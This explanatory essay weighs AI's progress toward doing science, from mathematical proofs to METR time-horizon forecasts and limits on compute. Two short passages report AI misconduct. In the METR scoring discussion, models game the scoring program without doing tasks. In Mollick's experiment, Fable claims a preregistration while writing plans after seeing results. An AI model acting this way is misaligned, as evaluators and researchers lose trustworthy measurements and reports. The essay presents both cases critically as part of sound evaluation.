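Claude's role in the 2026 results varied a great deal. It worked most independently on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says Claude wrote the 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, largely on its own. But Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Claude's task was to turn a known argument into a form that a computer could check.

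A result from August 2026 involved more discovery. Staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude tried 650 ideas without success before it assigned parts of the problem to about 60 subagents (copies of itself). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that this successful attempt took a day and a half.

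The staff contributed very little mathematics. TechSpot describes their input as largely encouragement, such as telling the model to believe in itself. Maynard said the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to supply one. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

The November proof needed an expert. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student and had studied the tools he thought it might require. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, by steering the work towards a simpler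 case he already understood. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line."

This is Alpöge's own account, and he has not published his prompts or how much computing he used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether another number theorist would have succeeded with the same model, or whether the model would have succeeded with just a few words of encouragement. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more compute. He first compared the discovery to taking a book from a library that contains every possible book. When a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the comparison left out Alpöge's agency and admitted that he did not know how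 to judge the achievement.

Human help is therefore the largest uncertainty in the mathematical evidence, and it includes earlier research as well as prompts. The fluid-equation results that Alpöge and Buckmaster made public in September followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years, just as the Yang–Mills proof followed Balaban's work. Human mathematicians also build on one another's work, so this doesn't disqualify the AI systems. But it means the record has many more examples of AI finishing a line of attack than of AI starting one.

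One possible exception is an OpenAI paper that thezvi mentions in a later newsletter. It might count as building a theory rather than just solving an existing problem, but mathematicians dispute what it should have cited, and the missing citations could make it look much less original.

Bensinger's final definition excludes mathematics, so the results on fluids and forces don't count either. They concern equations that physicists wrote down long ago, and Witten thinks the Yang–Mills proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. To test this, researchers have to give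 AI a task with no answer key.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished machine learning papers to agents, which are AI systems that can use a computer and work on their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, then a leading model. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

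Unpublished questions protect well against leaks, and the original authors know better than anyone what a worthwhile answer would look like, though they may be harder on answers that differ from their own. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are now out of date. The results are still informative, because agents that could write and run everything a research project required did not produce research that the people who posed the questions would accept.

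Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried something similar with a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. He asked it to find an unsolved empirical question in his field, get the data, preregister its methods (publish them before looking at the results), write the paper, and have other agents criticise it. It chose to study the effect of changing the fee for registering a company. Colorado had cut its fee from $50 to $1, and Fable estimated that registrations rose by about 17%. Britain had raised its fee from £12 to £50, and registrations there fell by about 17%. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that the extra companies in Colorado did little business.

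Mollick thought the question was important and the design clever, and on a first read he thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. He had spent less than an hour on it. But he judged the paper unpublishable as it stood. It was 182 pages long because Fable responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also hadn't really preregistered the study, because it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

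This is one professor's opinion of one paper in a social science, and he knew that a machine had written it. Nobody, including him, has fully checked the results. The test is still useful because the faults are so different from the invented facts and simple mistakes of older systems. When Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable could fix each problem in minutes once he pointed it out, but it didn't notice either one by itself.

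The evidence on whether AI can choose good research problems is thin but no longer negative. Fable picked a question that a specialist found worthwhile. In most of AI's celebrated mathematical results, people picked the problem, usually one that mathematicians had valued for generations. A productive scientist has to find good questions year after year, including ones that nobody else has thought of, and nobody has tested whether AI can do that.

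Current systems are much better at code and analysis. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed no human engineer, and Fable found its own data and wrote its own analysis code. For a second project of Mollick's, on whether all plots have something in common, it also read 1,186 stories from around the world. Some of the more dramatic figures deserve less trust. thezvi relays Eli Tyre's claim that 70 hours of his time with an AI subscription produced software that would once have taken at least 7,000 hours, but Fable itself made that estimate. Time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, measure this kind of ability more rigorously.

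Designing experiments falls somewhere in between. Fable's comparison of Colorado and Britain was sensibly designed, but it used events that had already happened. The same newsletter quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who considers two of Google's newest Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis. She had been studying how well AI systems write detective fiction, and the models sometimes suggested further tests that she hadn't thought of. Her experiments ran entirely on computers, where a badly designed one wastes a few minutes. In a laboratory it may waste a month and a batch of cells, so a chemist or biologist has to be much more selective about which experiments to run.

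### Into the laboratory

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings reached the version of Claude that made the discovery, the case combines two measurement errors. The answer had leaked through a conversation rather than a published benchmark, and the announcement left out people who had done much of the work. If the findings didn't reach that version, Claude may have independently found what a specialist group had taken years to establish. Outsiders can't yet tell which happened, so for now the enzyme is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology.

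AI-run laboratories have had a similar problem. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The robots had handled the powders well enough, and much of the trouble came from the software that read the X-ray patterns, which misidentified what the lab had made. AI was much weaker three years ago, but the case shows why the number of experiments a laboratory runs is a poor measure of the science it does.

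Hong and colleagues tested whether AI can guide inexperienced people through laboratory work. In their randomised trial, published in February 2026, some novices had help from AI and others had only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not measure what the systems of late 2026 could do, and nobody has published a comparable trial with newer models. The result is relevant to whether an AI could run a laboratory through human technicians, but a professional technician would need far less guidance than a novice. Even if newer models also failed to help novices, they might still be able to direct professionals.

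Computer-controlled equipment is the easier half of the problem. Mollick gave Fable a small USB keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick, for which he could find no public instructions. Fable read the code of two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to address each part, and turned it into a games console on the first attempt. Much modern laboratory equipment also runs on software, and a model that can do this can probably learn to operate a good deal of it. But laboratory equipment, unlike a keyboard, can get blocked or contaminated.

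Software still needs robots to do physical laboratory work. A-Lab's robots carried out a limited set of operations on powders, at fixed stations that engineers had arranged for them. A working chemist also has to clear a blocked filter, find the leak in a vacuum line, and notice that a solution has gone the wrong colour. Nothing in robotics compares with the mathematical results of 2026. Even Mollick, who calls Fable "almost" AGI, leaves interaction with the physical world out of his definition, while Bensinger explicitly includes it in his.

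### Believing and defending a result

A scientist who announces a result has to know why she believes it and be able to answer people who don't. The Riemann proof separates discovery from both of these abilities in a way that has hardly ever happened before. Alpöge says he isn't yet expert in the parts of the argument Claude worked out, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". One mathematician called it outrageous to publish under those conditions. Calegari disagreed because he sees no reason to throw away a correct proof, but he also wrote that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

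Explaining the proof has gone more slowly than checking it. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to a main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Lean has already certified the whole argument, so the gaps are only in the explanation. Two days of work is also not much evidence of how well the AI can explain. But a human author who had found the proof in the usual way could have filled those gaps from the start.

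Several newspapers' claim that Claude produced an unreadable written version of more than 250,000 pages is popular evidence on this point, but it should be dropped. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge later said that the number was a joke, though he also said that he couldn't produce anything readable and admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage". The 76,000-line rewrite of the proof shows that Anthropic's staff and Claude could remove most of the garbage within five days, but an argument short enough for a computer to check quickly may still be unclear to a mathematician.

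AI also reviews research, with mixed results. Mollick had GPT-6 Pro act as a peer reviewer of Fable's paper, and twice it found problems that needed fixing. Several people sent Calegari AI analyses that claimed to find serious errors in a separate attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who works without AI. Calegari doesn't take such reports at face value, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious. Referees and authors both need to judge which faults matter. Fable's paper grew to 182 pages because Fable treated every criticism as equally important.

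The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians before it recognises a solution. A Lean certificate can shorten the debate over whether a proof is correct, but it can't replace acceptance by other mathematicians. Chemistry and biology have no such certificate, and a result becomes established only when other laboratories reproduce it.

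The table compares AI with a working scientist as of December 2026. "Matched" means that AI does the work at least as well as a productive scientist, even if a person sets the task. "Partly matched" means that it sometimes does, but not reliably. The evidence for the rating on proof is much stronger than the evidence for any other rating.

| Part of the work | Verdict | Best evidence | Human help | Main doubt |
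|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Partly matched | Fable's question about company fees | Mollick chose the field | One question, in a social science |
| Theory and proof | Matched, in mathematics | The Riemann proof | An expert chose the approach, and his prompts are secret | Few signs of new theories, and little evidence outside mathematics |
| Code and analysis | Matched | Agents did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues | People set the questions | People have not fully checked many of the analyses |
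| Designing experiments | Partly matched | Fable's use of fee changes, and Piper's tests with Gemini | People set the goals | No good test with physical experiments |
| Operating equipment | Not matched | A-Lab's robots, and Fable's control of a keyboard | Engineers built and arranged A-Lab's equipment | Unplanned physical work |
| Judging and defending results | Partly matched | GPT-6 Pro's reviews of Fable's paper | Mollick judged whether the paper was publishable | AI often can't tell which faults matter |

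## Projecting a date from the length of tasks AI can do

Many numerical forecasts of AGI start from measurements of how well AI writes software. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. For years, that length has doubled every few months. A forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach tasks as long as a research project.

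### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds. One of the longer tasks, cited by emptysqua.re, is to make a Python program run faster on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

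METR then gives the model the same instructions and tools and runs it six times on each task. The model passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the length of a task, *p* is the model's predicted chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the logarithm is zero and *p* is exactly one half. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the regression uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen.

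For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would have a *b* of about 0.59. The curve then predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks, 24% of 64-hour tasks, and under 2% of tasks that would take a person a year.

A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and it usually works several times faster than the person would. Its chance of success varies from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

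### The series so far

METR (2026) released the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and re-estimated 14 models on it. The first five rows below come from that release. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

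| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
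| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite of tasks. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of evaluations, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

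Another estimate for the autumn, an indirect one, comes from Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, reproduces Todd's chart and explains the rule of thumb behind such conversions, which is that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

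### How fast the horizon doubles

Forecasters quote doubling times of three, four and seven months, all of which can come from METR's data. They differ mainly because the trend lines start in different years.

| Start of the line | Doubling time | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (about 7 months) | GPT-2 onwards, with older estimates for models from before 2023 |
| 2023 | 131 days (about 4 months) | GPT-4 onwards, on the new suite, with an interval of 107 to 161 days |
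| 2024 | 89 days (about 3 months) | The newest models only, with no published interval |

The 89-day doubling time is the least reliable, because only 11 models on the new suite led the field when they were released, and a line that starts in 2024 uses even fewer. The doubling time also depends on the tasks. On the old suite of 170 tasks, the line from 2023 gave 165 days instead of 131, a difference of about eight months over seven doublings.

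Errors in the human timings matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating each human time as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. This weakens Nathan Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

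ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that the difficulty of tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of the time they take people. He found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This partly supports an older objection by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that human working time is a strange way to measure how hard a problem is for a machine.

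Later measurements suggest that the fast trend since 2024 is real, although Fithian's result could mean that it only appeared because models crossed the easy stretch that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, at one hour, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours about 13 months later. That is at least four doublings, or one about every three months.

The speed-up may not extend to scientific work that is harder to check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. This is a good reason to keep the seven-month figure in a forecast about scientists, even though AI has recently improved faster at software tasks.

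### Working out the date

The number of doublings between today's horizon *h* and a target length *T* is log₂(*T*/*h*). Multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait.

The usual target is a working year of about 2,000 hours. From 16 hours, that is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. At four months each they take 28 months, and at seven months each they take 49. Starting from the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, about 3.1 hours, there are 9.3 doublings to go, which take 37 or 65 months. (Naam puts that horizon at 4 hours, which would make the dates one to three months earlier.) Counting from March 2026 gives these dates:

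| Starting point | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

Five of the six dates fall in the first few years of Bensinger's original window, which opens in April 2028, and the sixth falls before it opens. All six come before December 2031, when the window would open for a forecast of "5 years or 15" made today. Taken at face value, METR's data point to the near end of his forecast or earlier.

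The doubling time matters more than the exact starting point. Lengthening it from four months to seven delays the projected date of July 2028 by 21 months. The date would be about four months later if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, and about seven months earlier if it was 55 hours, the top.

A 16-hour horizon in March would have grown to about 64 hours by November if it doubled every four months, and to about 35 hours if it doubled every seven. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours fits the slower rate. But his estimate is indirect, and the 16-hour figure was a lower bound with a wide interval, so this is only a slight reason to prefer the later dates.

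Extrapolations of this kind have also underestimated the pace of progress. A related measure tests models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its developers predicted that the 50% horizon on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and might reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of that forecast.

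METR prefers an exponential trend because it fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A logistic trend, which eventually levels off, looks almost identical to an exponential in its early years, so no one can tell from the data where a ceiling might be. A constant doubling time also ignores limits on money, chips and power, which would slow progress, and any help that AI gives to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that this help was already speeding up progress.

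### Running out of long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and the best models now pass nearly everything. METR (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated" in a February progress report. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

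The shortage widens the intervals. The upper limit is about twice the estimate for GPT-4, but more than five times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. Models sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review the runs it finds, but METR still has to decide how to score the cheated ones. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in three of its six runs on a task, cheats in two and fails in one. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 75% if METR drops the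 cheated runs. In June 2026, METR obtained three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider any of them robust.

Scoring can also be too harsh. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost marks despite following their instructions correctly.

### Tidy software and untidy science

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people were wrong to take METR's first paper as proof that AGI would arrive within five years. It said the paper tells us little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR agrees with much of the reasoning. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a program can check. They almost never involve other people, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. Witkin points out that no model in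 the original data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

Most of a scientist's work is at the messy end. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of research, and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's real work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

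In reply, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a coarser version of the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in these fields had very different lengths but seemed to follow similar exponential trends. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

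If that is right, we can work out how much the dates shift when software is no longer used as a stand-in for science. Suppose the horizon for chemistry is a thousand times shorter than the horizon for software but doubles just as often. Chemistry is then ten doublings behind. That delays the 50% date by 40 months at the faster rate, from July 2028 to November 2031, and by 70 months at the slower one, from April 2030 to February 2036. Both later dates are still inside Bensinger's original window.

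The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the horizon grows as fast in laboratory science as in coding. Training on automatically marked problems has driven much of the progress in coding, but a new catalyst or cell line takes weeks to test. Nobody has built a suite of timed laboratory tasks and run a series of models on it, so we don't know whether the horizon for laboratory science has grown at a similar rate.

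### Half the time

Marcus returned to the subject in May 2026, when the result for Mythos Preview caused some panic online. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argued that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. A model that reaches 50% success on even METR's longest tasks still has plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%.

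His point is strong. On the curve worked out earlier, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and about four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. But the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so METR expects horizons at stricter standards to follow the same trend. If so, requiring 95% success delays the date by five doublings, or 20 to 35 months, but doesn't change the slope.

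Science needs less reliability from a model when failures are easy to spot. When a program can check a proof, failed attempts waste only computing time, so Claude could make hundreds of them in its work on the Riemann zeros. But repeated attempts help less than one might expect from the 50% figure. If a model had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in three tries on 88% of them. GPT-5 instead always succeeded on a third of tasks, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With that split, and even odds on the mixed third, three tries would produce a success on only 63% of tasks, because more tries don't help on the tasks the model always fails.

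Naam has the best evidence that agents' unreliability could make the projection wrong. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their agents succeed at real tasks inside the companies. From this data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

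The same company's figures look much better at longer task lengths. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A rough calculation reconciles this with Naam's finding. Put each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month:

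| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents learned to do many more long tasks but failed at short ones almost as often as before, so the curve became flatter. If both rates continued, OpenAI's agents would reach year-long tasks at 50% success in late 2030 and at 80% success around 2046, which is later than either version of Bensinger's window allows. The 2046 date is not a forecast, because a curve through two points is crude and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it shows how much the projected date depends on METR's expectation that every level of reliability improves at the same pace.

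There are two good replies to Naam. The first is that METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A 16-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an OpenAI researcher less than two hours, which is close to the 50% horizon in the table. Naam acknowledges this but answers that a tenfold difference can't explain a 33-fold gap at 80% success. The second reply is that researchers probably hand over harder work as their agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rose. The type of work does affect the success rate, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

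Naam also concedes that exponential growth soon closes a fixed gap, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. The later dates would hold only if growth were slower, and seven months of data from one company are not enough to show that it is.

### Why a year?

Forecasters use a target of 2,000 hours, or one working year, because it is roughly the scale of a substantial research project. Bensinger's threshold doesn't specify that figure, and a month or five years would also be defensible. A one-month target of 167 hours would move the 50% dates up to May 2027 and March 2028, both before his original window begins. A target of 10,000 hours, about the length of a doctorate, would move them back to April 2029 and August 2031. At a four-month doubling time, the dates for the shortest and longest targets are only two years apart, even though the longest target is 60 times the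 shortest.

A harder problem is that some long projects are easier than others to divide into short, separate tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have taken a person many years, but it consisted of thousands of smaller theorems that a computer could check one by one, so much of that work may not count as a long task under METR's rule. A year of laboratory work clearly does count as one when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The projected date could depend more on how much of science resembles the proof rather than the laboratory work than on whether the chosen task length is a month or a doctorate.

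METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve equal improvement, and above which the humans achieve more. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% gain in speed took roughly $2,500 of human work. Six models had up to $10,000 each per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which buys about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Newer models may do better. The contest resembles research more than most of METR's tasks do, because most of the human effort went into ideas that failed.

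Nobody can yet test the end of the projection directly. METR usually measures a task's length by timing a person doing it, so adding even one year-long task to its chart would require someone to work on it for a year. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

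## Correcting the projection for resources and deliberate slowdowns

METR's trend line shows only how fast the time horizon has grown. That growth came from companies buying more chips, hiring more researchers and getting more out of each chip. If those inputs grow more slowly, the horizon probably will too, and dates calculated from a constant doubling time will be too early. Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose.

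### The inputs and how people measure them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each chip does per second and the time it spends working. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, uses a slightly lower figure of about 4.2, the product of three yearly factors: 2.5 from increased spending on training, 1.3 from faster chips, and 1.3 from adapting chips to AI work.

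The total compute for training and running AI has grown more slowly, at about threefold a year. Training runs outpaced it because companies gave them a growing share of their chips. That share can't exceed 100%, so training runs can't outpace total compute indefinitely.

Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, is harder to measure. Estimates of the gain run from about 3x to about 60x a year, largely because they measure different things. The low estimates measure how much less compute a model needs each year to predict text equally well. The high ones measure how soon small models match what a leading model could do earlier. Small models can learn from the leading model's answers, so a high estimate partly reflects how fast others catch up, which may be a poor guide to how fast the leaders advance.

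80,000 Hours uses a tenfold gain every two years, or about 3x a year. Multiplying that by the growth in training compute gives "effective compute" that grows roughly 12x a year. At that rate, developers could train a model around 2028 with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### Why the growth may not last past 2030

Money is probably not the tightest limit. A training run of the size expected in 2028 would cost around $10 billion, and the leading AI companies already take in about $100 billion a year. The next hundredfold increase in compute would cost trillions of dollars. AI revenue could cover that if it kept growing more than threefold a year, as it has since 2022.

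Chips are a bigger problem. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips, and they already take up about half of its most advanced production. Once that share doubles, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year.

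In that case, the article estimates, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If compute grows 1.5x a year and efficiency still grows 3x, effective compute grows 4.5x a year instead of 12x, so the same progress takes about 3.3 years.

Efficiency gains would probably slow as well. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs a growing research workforce, and researchers need compute for their experiments. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry can't repeat this tenfold growth many times before running out of qualified people. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and the workforce slowed dramatically, two years of progress could take five to seven years.

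Electricity is a softer limit. At current levels of sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase in sales would raise that to 40% or more. The United States would have to build many power stations, which takes time and permits. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price.

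These limits imply that the yearly chance of reaching AGI is highest while the inputs are growing fastest and falls afterwards. The article's own rough probabilities imply a gentler fall than its argument suggests. They put 40% on transformative AI in the next few years and 30% on a slower route that gets there before 2036. If the first period ends with 2029, the chance is about 15% a year until then and about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035, assuming that AI hasn't already got there. The sharp drop would come after 2035. (The article adds that its probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.)

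The main reason to doubt the 2030 argument is that people have predicted the end of this trend before. In 2024 many thought progress was stalling because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, just as developers learned to train models to reason. Even someone who watched the inputs closely was too cautious, forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the best model had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier.

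Investors could also withdraw before any physical limit applies. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newsletter, one participant guessed that a collapse in investment would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres and hire their researchers. Another replied that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the supply of compute would stop accelerating. The reply is a good one, because although half-built data centres can keep the trend going for a while, growth through the 2030s depends on factories that nobody has started.

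### Ord's earlier slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. He argues that much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and from letting models think for longer.

Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so companies could increase it enormously just by moving chips from other work. It now uses most of the training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, so it can grow only as fast as the total. This evidence supports Ord's view, although the 80,000 Hours article is more optimistic than he is.

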